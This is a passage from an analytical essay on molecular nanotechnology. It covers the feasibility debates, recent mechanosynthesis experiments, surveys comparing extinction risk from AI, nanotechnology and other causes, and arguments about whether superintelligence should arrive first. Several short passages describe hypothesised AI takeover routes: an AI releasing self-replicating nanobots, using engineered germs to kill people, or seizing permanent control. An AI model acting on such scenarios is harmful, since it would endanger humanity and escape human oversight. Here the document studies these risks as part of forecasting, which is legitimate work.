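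Drexler replied later that year with several colleagues, including Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single arm brings the other. They accepted that stickiness would spoil some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would spoil them all. Ribosomes work without running into either problem. They also objected that Smalley had imagined machines placing a billion atoms a second, a thousand times Drexler's figure. At Smalley's speed, they said, diamond-like machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

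The two men had a final exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley agreed that nobody could build the many-fingered machine, and that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he thought that enzymes needed water, and that chemistry in water could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other important materials. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead, and predicted that pushing molecules together would usually give the wrong product. Drexler answered that his machines needed neither enzymes nor a solvent, and referred him to *Nanosystems*.

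The fat fingers objection fails because it applies to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Stickiness is a real difficulty, but it depends on the tool and surface. Smalley's question about the chemistry was his best point. In 2003 nobody had tested a set of tools that could build even a simple machine part.

### Heat and surfaces

Richard Jones, a British physicist, raised a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He accepted that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but he doubted that engineers should build them as tiny versions of ordinary machinery. At that scale, heat makes every part shake and flex, and surfaces cling to each other. Cells take advantage of both effects. Proteins fold as they jostle in water, and amino acids drift to the ribosome. Closely fitting diamond gears would have to work in spite of them.

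Drexler's answer to the shaking is stiffness. The typical distance that heat moves the tip of an arm is

√(*kT*/*s*)

where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *s* is the stiffness of the arm and *k* is a physical constant. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. That is accurate enough to hit the right atom. A tip with a hundredth of the stiffness would move ten times as far and often miss. The shaking is therefore a serious problem for soft machines that rely on position alone, but it does not rule out a stiff one.

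Jones had two other doubts about diamond-like machinery that its stiffness does not resolve. Atoms at the surface of a crystal often rearrange themselves into a more stable pattern, so a small diamond part might not keep the shape its designer intended. A factory would also have to take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules, which could react with its tools. Machines made of protein would avoid these problems, but would probably be too slow and soft to produce the sudden build-up of weapons that Gubrud feared.

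### What reviewers concluded

In 2006, a US National Research Council committee considered the question as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that molecular manufacturing might reach, and recommended funding experiments. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy (2014) that leaders in the field had pressed for a negative verdict, and that the committee had found no fundamental problem with his analysis. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with the committee's neutral conclusion.

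That conclusion is a problem for the war argument, which depends on how quickly factories can double, because the committee thought speed was one of the things nobody could predict.

Open Philanthropy began its own inquiry in 2014. In *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014*, Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that many of Drexler's details might be wrong but that nobody had disproved the basic idea. He attributed the slow progress partly to talk of grey goo, which had made the subject so disreputable that many scientists avoided it to protect their careers. He thought it extremely unlikely that either grey goo or international instability caused by molecular manufacturing would become a danger within ten years, and neither did.

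Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) concluded that there was little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) found that the field was still at an early stage and that old and speculative papers dominated its literature.

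In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal investigated "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's term for free-living diamond-like machines that an AI might release. The work titotal found was mostly computer simulation by a few enthusiasts, and none of it came close to a working machine. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build such replicators soon, but it is weaker evidence about stationary nanofactories.

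### Atoms placed one at a time

The most direct tests of mechanosynthesis come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. They use a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one maps a surface by holding a sharp metal tip very close to it and measuring a tiny electric current. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, but those atoms only rested on a metal surface, and a machine part needs strong bonds. Strong bonds are hard to make repeatedly with a metal tip because researchers seldom know how the atoms at its end are arranged.

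Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the two sides. They replaced the sharp tip with a flat-topped piece of silicon and scattered tall, three-legged molecules over the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a tip that can both map the silicon above it and react with it. They used a voltage to knock an iodine atom off the top of a molecule, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They then lined up the pair with the target, turned the voltage off, and moved the two sides together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until something reacted. They removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

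In May 2026 the company reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) that it could add atoms too. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive spot on the silicon, then pressed a molecule's carbon pair against it. When they pulled the molecule away, the carbon usually stayed behind. They arranged nine pairs in an X and attached new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. In one sequence of four steps, they built two of these chains side by side.

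| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps fail independently, all four would succeed about 70% of the time.

This disproves Smalley's strongest claims, because a single molecular tool made the intended bond in a vacuum, without extra fingers, water or an enzyme. Smalley was right, though, that pushing molecules together can easily give the wrong product. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon there in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead.

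They turned this fault into a second tool. In the original molecule, a germanium atom holds the carbon pair. They replaced it with a carbon atom, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. They also used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms and, in another test, to pick up a stray atom left by an earlier step. Chemists can apparently overcome stickiness by careful design, but they may need a separate design for each reaction.

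Jones's worry about surfaces also proved relevant. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gap sometimes rearranged themselves. This happened even at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where heat shakes atoms about nine times less than at room temperature. Anyone designing a larger object would have to predict such changes.

These results warrant caution. The researchers all work or have worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology, has filed patents, and keeps the underlying data private. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiments. Even a perfect record in 163 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

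### The distance to a nanofactory

A machine placing the 70 million atoms of Freitas's minimal replicator one by one would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of making no mistakes. CBN's error rates when placing carbon were between 3% and 16%. A machine that could find and repair its mistakes could be much less accurate, and removing the stray atom was a first step towards such repair.

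CBN's method is also slow, because the researchers rescan the site after each small approach and move to a fresh molecule after each transfer. At a hypothetical rate of one carbon pair a minute, a single microscope would take about 67 years to place as many atoms as Freitas's replicator might place in 100 seconds.

Many microscopes could work at once, but that alone would not make a nanofactory. The equipment fills a laboratory with vacuum chambers and refrigeration, and it can't make any of its own parts. So far it has made only flat patterns and short chains of atoms. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to build a solid block, a bearing or a motor, or to refill a used tool for reuse.

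### Building with DNA and proteins

Marblestone thought in 2014 that biological molecules were a more promising route. They assemble themselves in enormous numbers, so nobody has to place each atom. DNA is especially convenient because chemists can choose its sequence to make the strands fold into a planned shape.

In 2017 researchers at the California Institute of Technology made a DNA "robot" that wandered over a DNA board, picked up two kinds of molecules and sorted them. Each step took about five minutes. The next year a group in Munich reported a much faster DNA arm, which electric fields could swing round in milliseconds. These machines moved cargo but did not build anything out of strong bonds, and an arm made of DNA is far less stiff than the ones Drexler proposed.

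Proteins are more varied, and AI has made them much easier to design. In 2022 a group at the University of Washington published computer-designed proteins that assembled into an axle with a ring around it. The parts moved only because heat jostled them, and there was no motor to drive them in one direction. A useful machine would need a motor and some way to control what it made.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for work on assembling proteins into larger materials. According to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, the £50 million programme has funded 11 teams and will run until August 2029. Four teams are working on optical fibres, three on membranes that separate chemicals, and four on magnets without rare earths. In each case, proteins would act as a template for another material.

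Despite its name, the programme has a more modest goal than building a nanofactory. Its director, Jayapurna, said in a draft plan, *Universal Fabricator*, that it could produce a practically universal range of useful materials without atomically precise manufacturing. He expected a success rate of about 1% even for this goal.

ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) sets minimum targets for the teams. They should control features 10 nanometres across, about the length of 65 carbon bonds, in an object a centimetre long, and make more than a gram of solid material, or ten metres of fibre, a month. ARIA had not yet decided how to measure the share of proteins that end up in the right place, or what target to set for it. It calls the main obstacle the "Protein Assembly Problem". Researchers can now predict how one protein folds, but cannot yet make trillions of proteins organise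 themselves into a large, useful structure.

A programme like this could make much more material than CBN can, but with much less control over each atom. A nanofactory would need both high output and precise control, and neither approach yet offers a way to combine them.

### The forecasts

Early forecasters expected much faster progress. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reported that Chris Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. No nanofactory had been built by 2013, and at the present rate none will be built by 2033 either. Phoenix thought the technology's usefulness would drive people to develop it, but the first steps had few commercial uses, so companies had little reason to pay for them.

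In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities with a relevant doctorate, made a more cautious forecast. He guessed a 20 to 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology, meaning molecular manufacturing or anything else with similar abilities, was possible. He gave a 5 to 25% chance to a version close to Drexler's, in which stiff machines would make their own weight in products within three days for at most $1,000 a kilogram. If advanced nanotechnology was possible, his median date for its arrival was 2110. The economist Robin Hanson had guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

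Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040, without transformative AI arriving first, at 1 to 2%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He then estimated the chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 *after* such AI:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (it follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

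These total 4 to 5%. Snodin called his figures very rough and unstable, and they are most useful for showing what the answer depends on. Someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50% would get 10% from the same multiplication. The last factor might rise as well, because earlier AI would leave more time for nanotechnology to follow.

CBN's results give some reason to raise the estimate. Snodin knew about the project and thought it was receiving much of the world's well-directed funding, but he did not consider scanning microscopes the most promising approach. He also wrote that surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for technical progress to turn out easier than he expected. The company has since shown that it can choose where to make and break strong bonds. But this was always going to be one of the first steps, and most of the difficulties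 that led him to expect a long wait remain.

### How much AI could help

In Snodin's forecast, most of the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 depends on AI arriving first. AI already helps design proteins, and it might also help design mechanosynthesis tools. Cowie and colleagues used quantum-mechanical simulations to work out how a carbon pair moves from the tool to the silicon. Faster simulations could let an AI compare thousands of tools before a chemist made one. AI might also run the microscopes. The researchers can tell a tool's state from the images it produces, and Blue and colleagues suggest machine learning as one way to classify them.

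AI's success in predicting how proteins fold may be hard to repeat here. Those systems learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over about half a century, whereas CBN has reported only hundreds of reactions, all on silicon. An AI would therefore need data from many new experiments, which take time to run however fast the AI is.

Suppose people would need 60 years to develop a nanofactory, spending 40 on design and analysis and 20 waiting for experiments. An AI that thought a hundred times faster would still need a little over 20 years. To go much faster, it would have to learn more from each experiment or run many more at once. A superintelligence might do both, so we can't use these invented figures to estimate the fastest possible progress. But faster thinking alone would not let it skip the experiments, and nobody knows how many it would need.

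### What would change the assessment

Marblestone suggested several signs of progress to watch for, including three-dimensional products, cheaper raw materials and programmable miniature factories. Together with the weaknesses in the current experiments, they suggest some milestones:

- A machine carries out thousands of steps in a row with fewer than one uncorrected error in a thousand.
- Researchers build a solid part from several thousand atoms, and it keeps its shape at room temperature. A working bearing would be better still, since it would test Jones's doubts about surfaces and friction.
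- Used tools pick up new atoms and go back to work, and thousands of them work at once.
- A molecular machine makes working parts for another machine of the same kind.
- A system accepts cheap, impure raw materials. Marblestone saw no reason for anyone to attempt this yet, so a serious attempt would be a sign that the earlier problems were nearly solved.

The fourth milestone would matter most for the war argument, because an arms race based on rapid copying cannot begin without it. If researchers reached it, they could measure how long each copy took. If error rates instead stayed at a few per cent for another decade, or if every solid part collapsed into some other shape, it would be reasonable to put the chance of a diamond-like factory well below Snodin's guess.

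Governments would probably get some warning. Marblestone expected the work to develop openly, with a few years between important advances, and thought a secret programme would leave noticeable gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. Snodin thought outsiders might also notice if the relevant scientists suddenly stopped publishing. That sign would be harder to interpret now that a private company is producing some of the leading results, because the company might stop publishing just to protect its trade secrets.

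## What the published probability estimates say

Ranking these dangers by expected harm requires probabilities, and several groups have published estimates. The most useful source for comparing nanotechnological war with unfriendly AI is an informal survey in which the same people estimated both risks. In July 2008, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, asked participants at its conference on global catastrophic risks to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answer to each question.

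| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
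| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

Respondents thought nanotechnological weapons and AI equally likely to cause extinction, but they thought the weapons more likely to kill a billion people and two and a half times as likely to kill a million. For AI, they gave the same probability for a billion deaths as for extinction, as if an AI that could kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no refuge. They thought nuclear war a tenth as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people. They also thought a nanotechnology accident a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction, which agrees with Drexler's view that deliberate use is the main danger.

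The median chance of extinction was 5% for nanotechnological weapons but 4% for all wars, which looks inconsistent because a war fought with those weapons would count as a war. Some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists using the weapons, or different people may have answered the two questions. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some people left a blank to mean zero. They did not report how many people took part, and they advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

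The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Its last day included talks by Yudkowsky on AI and by Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing, so both dangers were probably easier to imagine there than elsewhere.

### The later figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he attributed about ten of those percentage points to unaligned AI and three to engineered pandemics. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology, which falls under "other" human-made risks, and he put those at about one in 50 altogether.

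The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar wrote up the results on AI with the institute, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, those on disease. The nuclear figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

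Most newer surveys cover only AI. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10% in a year. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a lower figure from the prediction website Metaculus. In mid-2026, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster.

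| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | Nanotech weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | – |
| Experts on each danger, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | – |
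| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | – |
| Experts on each danger, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | – | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | – | – | – |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% | – | – | – |
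| Experts / superforecasters, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% / 70% | – | – | – |

A dash means there is no separate figure. Ord's row contains his own judgements, the Metaculus figure comes from an average, and the rest are medians.

### Five times as dangerous, or a hundred

How the risk from AI compares with the risk from nuclear war depends on the source and on the outcome being estimated. In Ord's estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe (10% against 0.1%). In the superforecasters' estimates, it is about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), and the experts' estimates and the 2008 survey also give a ratio of about five. But the superforecasters considered AI only about half as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity (2.13% against 4%).

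Ord and the superforecasters disagreed about both the size of the risks and the ratios between them, although Hadshar wrote that they agreed on the ratios. Their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk differ by a factor of about 20. They disagreed even more about disease. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction.

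Someone who cares mainly about extinction would therefore rank AI first or joint first using any source that covers several dangers. If they cared mainly about mass death instead, they would rank nuclear war first using the superforecasters' figures and AI first using the experts'. The figures do not settle whether nuclear war or engineered disease should come second.

The probability estimates also don't determine where to spend money. At the start and end of the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the end, the organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk.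 They apparently thought AI was the more neglected problem in 2022. AI risk has since received much more attention, so their answers are a poor guide to where extra money would do the most good today.

### Who chose to answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, published in March 2026, reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The paper attributes much of the difference to the kind of people who attend such events.

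AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at six leading venues, which avoids that problem, but only 10% replied. Its organisers also think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Some of the missing researchers are very worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Others may be much less worried than the people who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

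The tournament's experts were unusual too. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken existential risk seriously. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were particularly open to unusual ideas. The nuclear medians also came from only 13 specialists, and the final medians for engineered disease from seven, so replacing one or two people could have changed them considerably.

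Choosing better-informed people might not remove the bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn about them. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Prominent individuals disagree even more than the groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

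Language models give much more uniform answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered AI Impacts' question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

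### What the question counts

If an AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, AI Impacts would count that as severe disempowerment, but it would not meet the tournament's definition of extinction. AI Impacts also set no deadline, whereas the tournament's forecasts only ran to 2100. Part of the gap between the researchers' 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore exist because they were predicting different things.

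"Catastrophic" can mean something much milder. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a loss of over $100 billion as one example of such an outcome, and Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that in 2005. The choice of threshold can also change which group gives the higher estimate. In 2026, superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts did to an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

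The categories also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a germ, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under disease. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and biosecurity specialists about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. Williams suggests that some of the tournament's experts may have been thinking of an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. Adding the AI and disease figures could therefore count the same deaths twice.

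Wording can change an estimate even when the outcome stays the same. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI.

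Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the wording of AI Impacts' question encourages alarming answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how sound its methods were. Answers to two other questions in the same survey suggest that wording is a serious problem. In 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098.

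### Judging forecasts that nobody can check

Weather forecasters improve by checking their predictions the next day, but nobody can do this with extinction, and even nuclear war offers little evidence. Many tournament participants started from the fact that no nuclear catastrophe had happened in 77 years. Some applied the *rule of three*, by which something that has not happened in *n* years probably has a chance below 3/*n* a year, which here gives just under 4%. The record alone therefore rules out very little, because a risk that high would make a catastrophe almost certain by 2100.

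Other participants counted near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, which may explain why the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe but seven times theirs for extinction.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other participants would say, and the organisers rewarded those who predicted the others best. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, well below the 0.38% of superforecasters as a whole. But the superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's views, so higher scores do not necessarily mean greater skill at forecasting extinction.

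Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

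Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly, so being right about the short term does not mean that the experts are right about extinction. Faster progress does give the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate. Those who answered a survey after the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The AI experts in that survey put it at 2%, or 6% on the same condition. The two groups would therefore still disagree about the risk of extinction even if they agreed about when human-level AI will arrive.

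### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. They offered money for persuasive arguments.

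Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. But the discussions made the disagreement clearer. On AI, sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be difficult and that an AI would have little reason to do it. Others replied that an AI could use germs, nanobots or weapons nobody had yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

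The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction from engineered disease grew between the surveys before and after the tournament. The superforecasters' probability estimate fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. The organisers had kept this question out of the debates because they feared spreading dangerous ideas, and only half of the 14 disease experts answered the second survey. The wider gap may therefore reflect a change in who responded more than anything people learned.

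Participants blamed the format for some of the stubbornness. One said his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies often took so long, more than a week, that he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. Another had wanted to arrange calls to explore the disagreements. Better conversations might have helped, but people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. So they may have disagreed less about particular technologies than about how easily civilisation could be destroyed, and arguing about the details of AI or disease would not resolve that disagreement.

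### How nanotechnology disappeared

Nanotechnology remained on some lists for several years after the Oxford conference. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, included it among twelve global risks in 2015. By 2020 Ord had put it in a miscellaneous category. In 2022 the tournament's organisers asked about extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes, but not from nanotechnology.

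The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%, so they may still have been worried about something the organisers left out. Medians need not add up, however, so the difference does not measure the missing risks, and nobody can tell how much of it people would have assigned to nanotechnology. The AI question also covered some of the old fear of nanotechnology, since participants mentioned nanobots as a way for AI to kill everyone. A survey organiser who thinks only an advanced AI could build such machines would not need a separate question about them.

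Slow progress towards a nanofactory was some evidence for a lower estimate, but nobody had shown that one was impossible. AI was also developing quickly enough to attract attention that might otherwise have gone to nanotechnology, so the change in the surveys probably reflects a shift in attention more than new evidence.

The 5% estimate from 2008 still looks too high. Even if we use Snodin's upper figure of 70% for the probability that advanced nanotechnology is possible, his median date of 2110 implies less than a 35% chance that it arrives before 2100. For its weapons to have a 5% chance of causing extinction by then, they would have to kill everyone in at least one in seven of the cases where the technology arrived before 2100. Gubrud gave good reasons to expect a war in those cases, but much weaker reasons to expect that it would leave no survivors.

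A lower figure would still be a guess. Researchers have surveyed people about AI risk many times since 2008, and the estimates now range from well below the original 5% to well above it. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group about nanotechnological weapons again, and CBN first succeeded in placing carbon atoms only after the tournament had ended.

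## Whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first

The surveys asked about each danger separately, but humanity may face superintelligence and molecular manufacturing one after the other, and success with one could make the other safer. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this is a reason to want superintelligence first. A friendly superintelligence could help stop people from using nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then still face superintelligence. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

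Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The year before, he had argued that this speed would be an advantage because it would shorten the gap between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence against them.

Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). His reason was that safe AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but said this was beside the point.

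### State risk and transition risk

Whether to hurry depends on whether each risk builds up over time. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is about twice as likely to hit the Earth in the next 20 years as in the next 10. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from going through a change once, however long the change takes. Most writers treat the creation of the first superintelligence as a transition risk. Hurrying reduces state risks because people spend less time exposed to them, but it doesn't reduce a transition risk and may leave people less prepared for it.

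Nanotechnological war is harder to classify. Bostrom treats nanotechnology as a one-time danger that people either survive or don't, but the standoff Gubrud described would stay dangerous for as long as rival states had nanofactories. If the standoff had a 1% chance of ending in extinction each year, the total risk would be about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. A superintelligence that arrived soon after nanotechnology could therefore still prevent most of the danger.

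In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology but was less keen to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on the book, he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. He therefore thought rapid progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable.

The notes also give a counter-argument based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops most life from spreading between the stars, since astronomers see no sign that any has. If the filter is a disaster ahead of us, it is probably not unfriendly AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space. Other dangers might then be worse than Bostrom thought. But the filter may equally lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, so the argument is weak evidence about the coming century.

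### Comparing the two orders

Suppose the arrival of nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and that of superintelligence a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 90% × 80% = 72%. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%.

This comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people used the extra time to make AI safer, developing nanotechnology first could be the better order. The chance of survival would then be 90% multiplied by the chance of surviving the safer AI. This product is more than 80% if the AI risk has fallen below about 11%. The AI risk would not have to fall as far if superintelligence removed only part of the danger from nanotechnology.

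| Share of the nanotechnology risk that AI removes | Survival if AI comes first | Nanotechnology first is better if delay cuts the AI risk below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 11.1% |
| Half | 76% | 15.6% |
| None | 72% | 20% |

If AI would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, the order makes no difference by itself, and any improvement in AI safety gained by waiting is enough to favour delaying AI.

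The relative size of the two dangers matters a great deal if delay can reduce the AI risk, though Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't matter if the AI risk stays the same. If the AI risk were 20% and the nanotechnology risk only 1%, waiting would be worthwhile even if it only reduced the AI risk to 19.2%. If the nanotechnology risk were above 20%, developing AI first would be better even if waiting made AI perfectly safe. Therefore, the more people fear nanotechnology relative to AI, the more reason they have to want AI first, as Yudkowsky did in 1999.

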